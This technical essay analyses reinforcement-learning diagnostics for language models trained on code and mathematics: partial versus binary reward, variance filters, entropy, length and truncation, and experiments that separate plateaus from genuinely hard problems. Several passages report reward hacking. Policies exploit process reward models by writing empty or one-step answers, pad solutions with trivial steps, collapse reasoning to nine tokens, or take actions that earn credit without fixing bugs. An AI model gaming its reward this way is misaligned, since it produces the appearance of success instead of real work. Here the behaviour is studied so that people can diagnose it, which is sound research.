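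A low share of zero-variance groups means that the policy has something to learn from, but what it learns may have little to do with full solutions. In *Beyond Binary*, between 60% and 70% of groups had zero variance for most of a binary-reward run. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead reduced that figure substantially, but the resulting model did worse on Codeforces problems. In Li and colleagues' partial-reward run, 77.5% of the groups with any variance contained at least three different scores, and 47% of the rollouts in those groups scored somewhere between 0 and 1. The final model was no better than the one trained with binary reward.

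In an extreme case, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter agent to fix bugs in whole code repositories. Under binary reward, every rollout had failed in almost every group. Verma added partial rewards for things like running commands and producing an edit, which eliminated the all-zero groups and kept the run stable. But the model was not fixing more bugs. At step 146 the average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than the 0.20 at step 16, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test.

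Verma concludes that the partial rewards encouraged activity instead of repair, and that a 14-billion-parameter model mostly can't learn to fix bugs of this kind under sparse reward. The first conclusion seems right. The second may also be right, but this run can't establish it, because a policy rewarded mainly for activity would probably have stayed near 5% even if it could have learned the repairs.

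The opposite mistake is to give up on a run because most of its groups have zero variance. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on hard competition mathematics with binary reward and eight rollouts per problem. On about 70% of steps, every rollout failed, so the reward and the loss were both exactly zero. Verma had already drafted the order to stop the run, but then checked the log again and saw that the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48. Verma concluded that the model was learning steadily on those steps.

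Part of the alarm probably came from the batch size. If the problems are drawn independently, these figures are possible only with one or two problems per step. (With three, the average reward on the successful steps could be at most 0.37.) The average reward over all steps was about $0.3 \times 0.48 = 0.14$. With 64 problems per step, the same policy would have produced a reward near 0.14 at almost every step, and the run wouldn't have looked dead. The share of zero-reward *steps* is therefore hard to interpret unless you know the number of problems per step. The share of zero-variance *groups* depends on the number of rollouts per group but not on the number of problems per step.

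The 0.48 is an average over steps chosen because something succeeded, so it would be well above zero even for a policy that had stopped improving. A rising solve rate on the same problems, or higher scores on problems kept out of training, would be better evidence of improvement. Verma uses held-out results to decide whether to continue a run. When the reward is flat and most groups have zero variance, Verma would change the data or the reward if the held-out score is flat too. If that score is improving, the run should continue, because the policy is learning from the minority of varied groups.

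When the reward is flat but the groups still vary, Verma suggests waiting, because the curves in these runs lagged the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. That figure comes from one person's runs, and Verma warns against treating it as a constant. The HAS run was flat for about 450 steps before it jumped, so any stopping rule based on that figure would have ended it too early.

### Entropy and reasoning that ignores the problem

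Most training logs also include entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about what to write next. A sharp fall is a reasonable warning that the policy has stopped exploring, but it doesn't identify partial credit as the cause. In Verma's first attempt at the repository task, which used binary reward, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. In the later run with partial rewards, it declined slowly from 0.51 to 0.30. The policy didn't learn to fix bugs in either run.

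Next-word entropy can also stay high on a plateau, because a policy that now writes only the every-pair program can still write it in many ways.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a related blind spot in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Let $X$ be the problem and $Z$ the reasoning that the policy writes for it. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

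$H(Z \mid X)$ is the entropy of the reasoning for a given problem, which is roughly what training logs record. $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, or how much one can tell from the reasoning about which problem it was written for. If the policy writes varied text that would fit any problem equally well, $H(Z \mid X)$ is high and $I(X;Z)$ is close to zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. The two-method policy from the earlier example is a simple case, because its choice of method doesn't depend on the problem.

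One way to estimate the mutual information between problems and reasoning during training is to compute the probability the policy assigns to each piece of reasoning given every problem in the batch, then check how often the true problem gives the highest probability. With 64 problems, reasoning that didn't depend on the problem would be matched correctly only 1.6% of the time.

In their experiments, mostly with Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles and mathematics, mutual information began to fall before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. Entropy's correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse results, if anything. A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and runs with similar mutual information must still have differed a lot in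 success.

Mutual information should detect only some partial-credit plateaus. It would be very low for a policy whose programs print "0" whatever the problem, as many of the Lua programs in *Agnostics* do. It could be high for a policy that carefully tailors a brute-force program to every problem, because each program depends on its problem. The second policy has settled for partial credit just as much as the first, but this would be visible only in the test results or the programs themselves.

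### Why high variance can mislead under partial reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to groups whose rewards hardly vary. The part of the update that comes from the task shrinks with the variance. Many runs also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for entropy, and the part that comes from these terms stays the same. On low-variance problems, these terms make up most of the update and pull the reasoning in the same direction whatever the problem is. This can't explain any loss of variety in the runs of *Beyond Binary* or Li and colleagues, which had no such penalty.

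The evidence that low variance does harm is fairly direct. Wang and colleagues split the problems into four equal groups by reward variance and trained a separate run on each. Both task success and mutual information got steadily worse from the highest-variance group to the lowest. They therefore propose a filter that ranks the problems in each batch by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. Averaged over four tasks, the filter raised peak success by 6.9 points with PPO and 3.7 points with GRPO, although GRPO lost 3 points on one of the tasks. In a navigation task with adjustable randomness, the filter's advantage disappeared when 80% or more of the moves were random, because the differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

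Under partial reward, a filter like this could drop the groups that matter most. Suppose one group of 16 rollouts for the pair-counting problem has eight every-pair programs, which score 0.7, and eight broken ones, which score 0. The variance of its rewards is about 0.12. A second group has fifteen every-pair programs and one full solution, which scores 1. Its variance is only about 0.005, because only one rollout has a different reward and 1 is not far from 0.7. In a batch with seven groups of the first kind and one of the second, the 90% filter would keep the seven and drop the only group with a full solution. Under binary reward, it would keep only that group, because every reward in the other seven would be 0.

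The same arithmetic means that average variance can mislead as a sign of a run's health. With partial reward, the average mostly reflects how often the policy writes broken code. It can fall by more than 90% while the policy goes from no full solutions to one in every group. Separately plotting the number of groups that contain both a full solution and a failure avoids this problem, because that number doesn't depend on how much partial credit the failures earn.

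## Shorter, longer and truncated rollouts

Training logs usually include average response length. In the pair-counting problem, a policy that settles for the every-pair program should write shorter responses, because that program takes little reasoning while the lookup table may take a lot. But average length also falls when a policy becomes more concise or when the batch contains more easy problems. Some rewards even make a policy write longer responses while it solves fewer problems.

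### What goes into the average

A rollout ends because the policy stops or because it reaches a limit. If a share $\tau$ of the rollouts reach a limit of $C$ tokens, and the others have an average length of $\ell$, the overall average is

$$\bar L = \tau\,C + (1-\tau)\,\ell .$$

If the limit is 4,000 tokens and $\ell$ is about 2,000, a ten-percentage-point drop in the truncated share lowers the average length by about 200 tokens, even if the rollouts that end on their own are no shorter than before. The average also understates how long the rollouts would have been without the limit, because a truncated rollout counts as 4,000 tokens whether it would have ended at 4,100 or 40,000.

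The log should therefore store a stop reason for every rollout. Guessing the reason from the length is unreliable because an agent may have a token limit, a turn limit and a time limit, and a long prompt can leave less room for the response. It also helps to mark truncated rollouts that were repeating themselves, since they weren't about to finish. Repetitive text is easy to detect because it compresses to a small fraction of its size.

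The mix of problems can change the average too. If easy problems take 500 tokens and hard ones take 3,000, going from an even mix to 70% easy problems lowers the average from 1,750 to 1,250, although the policy behaves exactly as before. This can happen without anyone changing the dataset. A filter that drops groups with little variance in reward, like the one in *RAGEN-2*, selects different problems as the policy learns. The change in average length splits exactly into two parts:

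$$\Delta \bar L = \sum_i \tilde w_i\,\Delta L_i + \sum_i \tilde L_i\,\Delta w_i .$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of rollouts that come from problem $i$, $L_i$ is their average length, and a tilde again marks the average of the values at the two checkpoints. The first sum is the change in length within problems, and the second is the change due to a different mix of problems. Keeping each problem's share of rollouts the same at every checkpoint makes the second sum zero.

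### A shorter average with the same number of full solutions

The table shows an invented case, with 1,000 rollouts for the pair-counting problem from each of two checkpoints and a limit of 4,000 tokens.

| How the rollout ended | Rollouts at each checkpoint | Average length, early | Average length, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stopped, full solution | 20 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Policy stopped, partial solution | 800 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
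| Truncated | 180 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All rollouts | 1,000 | 2,380 | 1,580 |

The average rollout length falls by a third, entirely because the policy now ends its partial answers sooner. The full-solve rate and the share of truncated rollouts stay the same.

The meaning of the 1,000-token drop depends on how the early rollouts used those tokens. If they wrote the every-pair program and then looked for a faster method before giving up, the policy has stopped looking for one. Partial reward can teach it to stop even without a length penalty, because more searching can break a working program or reach the token limit, and either may lose the 0.7 reward. But if the early rollouts spent those tokens rechecking the same program, the policy has lost very little. You can easily tell the two cases apart by reading twenty early responses, or from the attempt rate if it counts abandoned attempts.

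Average lengths by outcome can mislead when they combine easy and hard problems, because most full solutions come from the easy ones. Suppose one problem gets 90 full solutions of 600 tokens and 10 partial ones of 400, while a harder one gets 5 full solutions of 3,000 tokens and 95 partial ones of 1,500. Over both problems, full solutions average about 730 tokens and partial ones about 1,400, so full solutions seem to be about half as long, although on each problem they are at least 50% longer. Anyone setting a token limit from the overall averages would underestimate how many tokens full solutions to the harder problem need.

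### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, so it gives partial credit for reasoning. The way a training run combines these scores can make the policy write longer or shorter solutions.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, and some runs used these step scores as the only reward. The reward for a response was approximately its lowest step score, so each further step could lower the reward. If every step had an independent 95% chance of scoring well, every step would score well in about 66% of eight-step solutions, compared with 95% of responses that stopped after one step.

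They compared two reward models, and the policy learned to exploit both:

- One had learned from human labels for each step. Around training step 30, response length fell sharply and the policy began to write almost nothing, sometimes just two line breaks. The reward model gave these responses about 0.65.
- The other had learned without human labels. Around training step 100, the policy began to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote that the two cases were $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and ended there. The published examples earned between 0.94 and 0.99.

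A plot of average length would show a collapse in both runs, but only the run with the label-free reward model settled on something like a partial solution. At the last checkpoint saved before then, its policy solved about 73% of MATH-500, a standard set of test problems. This fits the definition of a partial-credit plateau well, since full solutions were clearly within reach and the reward led the policy away from them. The length curve alone wouldn't show this because it doesn't include the earlier success rate.

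In the same paper, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model on labels produced by the label-free model. This time the policy wrote a complete solution as one long step. The number of steps again fell to one, but the published example contains all the reasoning and the right answer, so steps and tokens need separate curves.

The number of steps can also grow. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several rewards based on a process reward model. In one version, 60% of the reward came from the reward model's assessment of the whole solution and 40% from the share of steps it marked correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270, with basic additions spread over several steps. This reward design gave the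 lowest test accuracy of those they compared.

Padding can affect training even though it raises the reward only slightly. A failed solution with one wrong step gets a reward of $0.4 \times 18/19 = 0.379$ if it has 19 steps and $0.4 \times 38/39 = 0.390$ if it has 39. When every rollout in a group has the same verdict, small differences like this are the only ones left, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns them into full-sized advantages.

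Rahman and colleagues used a reward with similar step judgments but divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the step count collapsed instead of growing. The policy put entire solutions inside a single pair of step markers, because one correct step out of one earned the full score.

Averaging doesn't always encourage padding, either. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with PPO on essays, reports and other writing tasks. A judge model compared each text with a reference text. If the policy's text at least tied, this comparison determined 25% of the reward, and the other 75% was an average over the passages in which the policy criticised and revised its own draft. A passage scored +1 if it found a real problem and proposed a suitable fix that the final text used, and −1 otherwise. A needless criticism therefore lowered the average, whereas Rahman and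 colleagues' judge credited needless additions if they were correct. Adding steps raises an average if the judge scores them above the current average, and cutting steps raises it if the judge scores them below.

The policy had a strong incentive to cut bad revision passages. A text that beat the reference but had only bad revision passages received a reward of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$, less than the 0 for a text that lost. The policy's reasoning was about 20% shorter than that of a policy trained on the final text alone. It scored slightly higher on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks (83.8 against 82.2), and higher on a separate measure of revision quality (0.81 against 0.66). That measure uses the same criteria as the reward, so the second gain is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. These figures compare two finished models, so they don't show how length changed during either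 run, but they do show that shorter reasoning can go with equal or better work.

### Nine tokens and a recovered reward

On some tasks, a policy can also cut its responses to almost nothing and still earn full reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had done better on a benchmark. A correct prediction earned +3 and a wrong one −3, and the format could add or subtract up to one point.

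Near training step 24,000, responses suddenly became much longer and the reward dropped. Then the length fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to about its earlier level. The policy had stopped reasoning and was now writing only the required markers and its prediction.

Truncation may explain both changes. Responses were limited to 3,600 tokens, and one that reached the limit before giving a prediction would presumably have received the −3 and lost format points too. Very short responses avoid that risk. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report stop reasons. A plot of the share of responses truncated over training would have shown whether it is right.

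Mule and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking because they wanted readable reasoning, but a nine-token response with the right prediction earned full reward. Penalizing responses under 600 characters and changing another training setting made the responses long again, but the policy repeated three or four sentences before its prediction instead of reasoning.

The training algorithm can affect length too. Mule and colleagues also trained two models from a checkpoint that had first learned from examples of reasoning. Both had the same reward, but one was trained with DAPO and the other with a different variant, Dr. GRPO. The DAPO model kept writing coherent reasoning, while the Dr. GRPO model's reasoning shrank during training, often to a superficial remark such as that one idea was more recent. Both models were right on 71.35% of the test pairs.

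Standard GRPO itself has a length bias. The version that Rahman and colleagues used averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so at the same negative advantage, each token of a 4,000-token failure is penalized a quarter as much as each token of a 1,000-token failure. Failed responses can become longer for this reason alone, which is easy to mistake for extra reasoning on a difficult problem.

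### When the limit removes full solutions first

If full solutions to a problem are longer than partial ones, a token limit cuts off more of the full solutions. Suppose that, without a limit, the lengths of both kinds of response would be normally distributed, with successful lookup-table responses averaging 4,400 tokens (standard deviation 1,000) and every-pair responses averaging 2,000 (standard deviation 500). A limit of 4,000 tokens would leave nearly all the every-pair responses intact but only about 34% of the lookup-table ones. A policy that could solve the problem in 10% of rollouts would then appear to solve it in 3.4%.

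The limit also changes what the policy learns. Suppose an attempt at the lookup table would succeed 70% of the time without a limit, and failed attempts score 0.3. An attempt would then earn 0.79 on average, more than the 0.7 partial reward for the every-pair program. If truncated rollouts score 0 and the limit cuts off successful and failed attempts at the same rate, the average falls below 0.7 once more than about 11% of attempts are cut off. The policy then learns to write the every-pair program, even though most attempts at the lookup table would succeed without the limit.

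Once the policy writes only short partial answers, hardly any rollouts reach the length limit, so **a low truncated share late in the run doesn't rule out the limit as the cause.** If truncation was common early in the run and then disappeared while the full-solve rate stayed flat, the limit may be the cause.

Some training code leaves truncated rollouts out of the update instead of scoring them 0. This avoids teaching the policy to be brief, but solutions too long to finish still get no reward, so the policy can't learn from them.

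### Raising the limit

One version of the check saves compute by skipping training. It consists of sampling the same problems from a frozen checkpoint with a much higher length limit and counting the full solutions. Because the policy writes from left to right, continuing each truncated rollout from where it stopped gives the same result on average as sampling with the higher limit from the start, unless the prompt includes the length limit.

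Here are three possible results for the 180 truncated rollouts in the earlier example, continued up to 16,000 tokens.

| Rollouts that finish | Full solutions among them | Full-solve rate over all 1,000 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 8% | The limit was hiding most full solutions |
| 150 | 0 | 2% | These attempts fail even with enough room |
| 20 | 0 | 2% | Most are repeating themselves or searching without an end |

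None of the 150 finished rollouts succeeded, which puts the usual 95% upper bound on their success rate at about 2%. This is decent evidence that the length limit isn't the main problem, at least for this checkpoint.

Many teams would first try doubling the length limit. As a rough guide, if 18% of rollouts were unfinished at the first limit, and an unfinished rollout were equally likely to finish in each stretch of the same length, about 3% would be unfinished at twice that limit ($0.18^2 = 0.032$). If 15% are still unfinished, raising the limit again is unlikely to help much, and it makes more sense to read the unfinished rollouts.

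The starting model should go through the same test. If it succeeds in 6% of rollouts at the doubled limit and the trained policy succeeds in 3%, truncation can't account for the whole difference. The policy may have learned a wasteful way of searching, such as trying combinations one after another and returning to ones it has already ruled out. A higher limit lets such a search run longer but doesn't make it more efficient.

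Continuing truncated rollouts won't reveal the problem in a policy that has already learned to stop short, because few of its rollouts are truncated. The team has to raise the length limit in training too. To do this, they go back to a checkpoint from before the truncated share fell, then train one copy with the old limit and one with a higher limit for the same number of steps. They need to test both copies with the same high limit, so that differences in the results reflect what the copies learned and not how long their answers could be. If only the copy trained with the higher limit learns full solutions, the old limit caused the policy to settle for partial credit.

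Some models have too little context to allow a higher response limit. Gadetsky and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B up to 8,192 tokens per response, but had to keep the Qwen2.5-Math models at 4,096 because of their limited context. With such a model, a team can test the same idea on versions of the problem that need shorter responses. For the pair-counting problem, the team could supply the code that reads the input.

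### Which length patterns favour which explanation

Shorter rollouts suggest that a model has settled for partial credit if, on the same problems, its partial answers end earlier and the longer full solutions it used to write disappear. Most of the evidence comes from the loss of full solutions. If the model never wrote any, its partial answers are just as likely to be getting shorter because the problems are too hard for it, since a model that never finds a full solution also earns no extra reward for continuing to search.

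When the policy keeps making long attempts and almost all of them fail, even after the team has continued the truncated ones, genuine difficulty becomes more likely. The attempts should be real, since padding and repetition also make failures longer. A policy that will improve suddenly later in training could look the same, so this pattern is mainly evidence against a plateau or the token limit as the explanation.

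A change in average rollout length favours neither explanation if it disappears on a fixed set of problems, or if full solutions get shorter or longer along with the other rollouts. A change in the number of steps also favours neither if the reward depends on that number. A high share of truncated rollouts favours neither until someone has continued those rollouts past the cutoff.

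## Experiments that separate a plateau from a problem that is too hard

A training log covers one reward, one starting point and one mix of problems. A team can find out what would have happened under different conditions by changing one of these and comparing the results. Watching the same run for longer won't show this.

A training experiment needs a control, which is a copy of the same checkpoint trained for the same number of steps with nothing changed. Otherwise, a late jump that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the change. One run of each kind may also be too few. In the instruction-following experiment with two constraints, the model learned both constraints from binary reward in only about half of the runs. If a change works half the time, three runs will all fail 12.5% of the time, and five will all fail about 3% of the time.

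It's worth running a known correct solution through the checker first. If that solution fails, none of these experiments can give a meaningful result.

### Sampling heavily from old and new checkpoints

The simplest experiment changes only the checkpoint that generates the rollouts. It compares the number of full solutions from the starting model, a checkpoint from early in the run and the current one. Each generates the same large number of rollouts per problem, say 256, with the same prompt, temperature and token limit. For 100 stalled problems this takes 76,800 rollouts, the same number as in 100 training steps of the HAS run. At that run's speed, it would take at most 115 processor-hours, and probably less because there are no updates to compute.

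The table gives possible counts for the pair-counting problem.

| Starting model | Early checkpoint | Current checkpoint | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 256 | 3 of 256 | 0 of 256 | Training has probably displaced full solutions |
| 0 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 0 of 256 | Training found full solutions and then lost them |
| 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 | 6 of 256 | The run is still improving |
| 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 | Undecided |

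The top two rows point to a plateau, provided the partial score is still high. If the partial score has also collapsed, something has damaged the policy more generally. The counts show that the model could produce full solutions, and they identify a checkpoint to go back to. They don't show that partial credit was responsible, since binary reward can also narrow a policy.

Six successes from the older checkpoint and none from the newer one are fairly convincing if you chose the problem in advance. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, all six would come from the older one only 1.6% of the time. The same result is much less convincing if you picked the problem because it was the most striking of a hundred. Suppose 1,000 problems each have a success rate of 1% that training never changes, and each checkpoint gets 64 rollouts per problem. On average, 249 problems would seem to have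 lost their full solutions because only the older checkpoint solved them, and another 249 would seem to have gained them.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) shows how misleading such lists can be. Yang compared released models with the models they were trained from, using eight rollouts per problem, and checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect on eight problems chosen because one version of a model had solved each at least once in 16 tries. That version's accuracy on them fell from 9.4% in the original rollouts to 3.6% with 256 samples.

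One precaution is to choose the problems with half of the rollouts and measure their success rates with the other half. Another is to count changes in both directions, as Yang does. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on training a model to write program specifications, the trained model alone solved 33 of 300 problems within 256 rollouts and its starting model alone solved one, which is far too lopsided for chance. *AuXSpec* also saved compute by drawing extra rollouts only for problems that were still unsolved. That is enough to show which problems a checkpoint can solve, but comparing success rates requires the same number of rollouts for each.

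A tight token limit can also make full solutions seem to appear or vanish between checkpoints, because one may write longer responses than the other. Yang therefore counts a problem as unsolved only if the model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

**If no checkpoint produces a full solution, the experiment is inconclusive.** In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Ordinary reinforcement learning with binary reward on 256 of these problems still raised pass@1 to 13.6%. Part of the reason is that the untrained model could occasionally solve some of them. In a later measurement, it solved the problems in 0.57% of rollouts, which was enough to give training an occasional success.

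Even much heavier sampling doesn't settle whether a problem is too hard. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a controlled study with synthetic problems, the starting model produced practically no full solutions to the hardest problems, even with 1,024 rollouts per problem. After reinforcement learning, 16 rollouts reliably included one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three competition problems that neither the starting model nor its GRPO-trained version solved, but a version trained with a different objective did. The evidence is only 15 correct rollouts, though both of the other models assigned them very low probability.

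Verma cancelled a planned longer training run on this kind of evidence. Given 64 rollouts for each of 30 problems, the starting model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the starting model had missed. Cancelling the run may have been a sensible use of the budget, but the result doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned to solve those ten problems. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that a different recipe for long training might have done better.

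### Starting from part of a correct solution

If sampling has not produced a full solution, the next step is to give the policy part of one. The experimenter cuts a known solution at several points, for example after 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, puts each opening part, or prefix, into the prompt with an instruction to continue from there, and draws 64 rollouts from each prompt. The empty prefix and the whole solution serve as controls, which brings the total to 384 rollouts per problem for each checkpoint, with no training.

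For the pair-counting problem, a short prefix might say only to go through the list once and keep a lookup table of the numbers already seen. If success then rises from nearly zero to 60%, the policy can write the program but hardly ever chooses the method. If a share $s$ of rollouts succeed from the prefix and a share $f$ succeed without it, the policy reaches an equivalent point unaided in roughly $f/s$ of its rollouts at most. With no successes in 256 ordinary rollouts, $f$ is probably below 1.2%, so with $s$ at 60% the policy picks the lookup table less than 2% of the time.

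If the policy succeeds only when at least three quarters of the solution is in the prompt, the problem is more likely to be too hard for it. Even that success may be copying, since the last part of a solution can give the answer away. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, tested a similar series of prefixes and expected near-perfect success with the whole solution in the prompt. If the policy fails even then, the cause is probably the instruction or the checker.

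Repeating the experiment on several checkpoints can also reveal a change when the full-solve rate is too low to show it. If the starting model needs half of the solution to complete the rest and the current policy needs only a tenth, training is making progress. If the current policy needs more than the starting model did, training has made it worse at completing that solution.

Qu and colleagues also trained on guided starts. For each hard problem, they chose the shortest prefix from which the untrained model succeeded at least once, or a random short prefix if none worked. They then trained on an equal mix of problems with and without their prefixes. The table gives percentage scores on the original problems, without prefixes.

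| Training problems | Pass@1, unguided | Pass@1, guided | Pass@16, unguided | Pass@16, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | – | 7.4 | – |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

On the hard problems alone, guided starts raised pass@16 by almost ten points, so this model could learn to solve some problems that ordinary training had left unsolved. Pass@1 improved only slightly because ordinary training was already doing fairly well. These scores are on the training problems, so they could include some memorised answers, although guided training also improved results on two separate competition benchmarks.

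A model that succeeds with a guiding prefix may still fail without it. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase any of the guidance. Compared with the normal instruction, this made training work better on the guided problems but lowered pass@32 on the unguided ones. Their explanation is that a model that restates and rechecks the guidance also practises reasoning it could plausibly reach by itself. A team that trains with guidance should therefore judge the result only on unguided problems.

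A negative result leaves several possibilities open. If all 64 attempts from a prefix fail, the success rate from that prefix could still be as high as 4.6%. The policy may be poor at continuing text in someone else's style, or the reference solution may use a method that doesn't suit the policy when another would have worked. Qu and colleagues expect that the model lacks the necessary knowledge for some harder problems, and that guidance alone may not be enough for these.

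### Switching the reward

Guided starts can show that a problem is not too hard for the policy, but not that partial credit kept the policy from solving it. A researcher can test for this by training two copies of a checkpoint on the same problems, one with partial reward and one with binary reward. If only the copy with binary reward learns to solve them, and repeated runs give the same result, partial credit was keeping the policy from solving them. Training both copies for 500 steps each would take about 1,150 processor-hours at the speed of the HAS run.

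Whether a switch to binary reward succeeds can depend on the checkpoint it starts from. In the worked example of a stalling policy, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a full solution at the beginning, but only one in 370 does at the end. Binary reward would have plenty to reinforce from the early checkpoint and almost nothing from the late one, so a switch that fails from a late checkpoint is weak evidence that the problem is too hard. A better test starts from the checkpoint that produced the most full solutions under heavy sampling.

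In the HAS experiment by Sun and colleagues, the switch worked when it started from a checkpoint already trained with partial reward. Its effect appeared in a late jump, so a comparison that ended before then would not have shown it.

Li and colleagues made the same switch on ordinary coding problems, after 256 of 768 steps. Their two-stage run reached a pass@1 of 40.6%, which only matched the result of using binary reward throughout.

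The two results are compatible. Binary reward alone led to at least one full solution on about 77% of Li and colleagues' training problems, which left less for a warm-up to add. Their problems were also much less alike than the HAS puzzles, and each came up only about nine times after the switch, compared with about 29 times during the flat stretch on HAS. A few problems could have been on a plateau without visibly affecting the average. A team should therefore compare the two rewards on the stalled problems rather than on the overall average, and keep the mix of problems the same in both copies.

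A negative result with binary reward is also weaker evidence when the task is long. Fu and colleagues analyse a task with $n$ parts. The policy gets each part right with probability $p$ once it has done whatever that part depends on. Under binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. With $p = 0.8$, going from 10 parts to 40 makes the ratio about 28 times smaller, so a policy could be quite good at every part of a long task and still learn almost nothing from binary reward.

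### A partial reward with the same best policies

Fu and colleagues propose a reward for such cases, called progressive point matching. They break a reference solution into $n$ intermediate results, or reasoning points, of which the last is the final answer. A judge model counts how many of these points a rollout has reached, and each segment of the rollout earns the increase in that count:

$$r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t).$$

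Here $\phi(s_t)$ is the number of points reached before segment $t$. The segment rewards add up to the final count. A rollout that reaches the right answer by a different route gets credit for all $n$ points, so there is no penalty for departing from the reference.

If some policy can reach the answer with certainty, the best policies under this reward are the same as under binary reward, because the total can never exceed $n$ and its average equals $n$ only if every rollout reaches the answer.

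If the policy can't reach the answer with certainty, the best option under point matching can differ from the best under binary reward. Suppose there are ten points, and the policy has no better options than collecting seven every time or trying something riskier, which reaches the answer half the time and otherwise collects two points. The risky option averages six points, so the safe one is better under point matching. Under binary reward the risky option is better, because the safe one never reaches the answer.

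We also can't infer much about plateaus from the guarantee, because ordinary partial reward satisfies it too. The average share of tests passed reaches its maximum of 1 only if every program passes every test. Training settles on partial solutions because of how the policy changes during training, which can differ greatly between two rewards with the same best policies.

Point matching is a useful test because it gives credit for the steps a program reaches rather than the tests it passes. The every-pair program passes seven of the ten tests but reaches few of the steps in a lookup-table solution, so it would lose most of its credit. If the policy learned the full solution under point matching but not under the share of tests passed, the tests probably rewarded the wrong kind of progress. But point matching also uses information from a reference solution, which may explain the difference.

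In Fu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic arithmetic problems, the advantage of point matching over binary reward depended on problem length. At length 8, a small model solved 65% of problems after training with point matching and 68% after training with binary reward. The figures were 42% and 8% at length 16, and 19% and 9% at length 24. They also trained on problems from Qu and colleagues' hard set that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts. Point matching did better there than both GRPO and guided starts.

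In that last experiment, Fu and colleagues trained one policy with a limit of 8,000 tokens and another with 4,000, then tested both with 16,000. The policy trained with the higher limit did worse, because it had learned to guess early and stop. At 4,000 tokens, full solutions were so far out of reach that guessing earned no reward, and the policy kept working through the intermediate points. Anyone who had run only the 8,000-token version might have underestimated what a policy could learn from the reward.

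The method needs a reference solution for every problem and one call to the judge per segment, or 3,072 calls per step with 768 rollouts of four segments each. If the method fails, the problems may be too hard, but the judge may also have missed points that the policy reached, or the reference may have been a poor guide.

### Measuring whether an update favours a full solution

A gradient probe can show whether partial reward is moving the policy in a useful direction without a long training run. Li and colleagues take a group of rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for a problem $x$, none of which is a full solution, and apply one small update to a copy of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

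$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size. They then measure how much the update changes the log-probability of a known full solution $y^*$ that is not in the group:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, partial reward has made the full solution more likely. For a small step,

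$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \langle g_i, g^* \rangle,$$

where $g_i$ and $g^*$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of $y_i$ and $y^*$. These inner products have the same role as the shared features in the theory of why training settles. They measure whether practice at one program helps with another.

Suppose a group for the pair-counting problem contains two every-pair programs, a lookup-table program with a serious bug, and a broken program. Their scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, so their advantages without GRPO's scaling are +0.3, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. Let their inner products with the correct lookup-table program be 1, 1, 3 and 0. The sum is $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.6 - 0 = 0$. The every-pair programs help a little because they share some code with the correct program, but the update also pushes down the buggy lookup-table program, which resembles the correct one most. The two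 effects cancel, even though every rollout has a non-zero advantage.

Li and colleagues ran the probe on the same 392 early groups whose failed programs a judge model had classified. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied the full solution for each problem. The $\Delta$ values clustered closely around zero. As a control, they added a rewritten version of the full solution to each group, with a reward of 1. The values then rose noticeably under both partial and binary reward, so the probe can detect a useful update when there is one.

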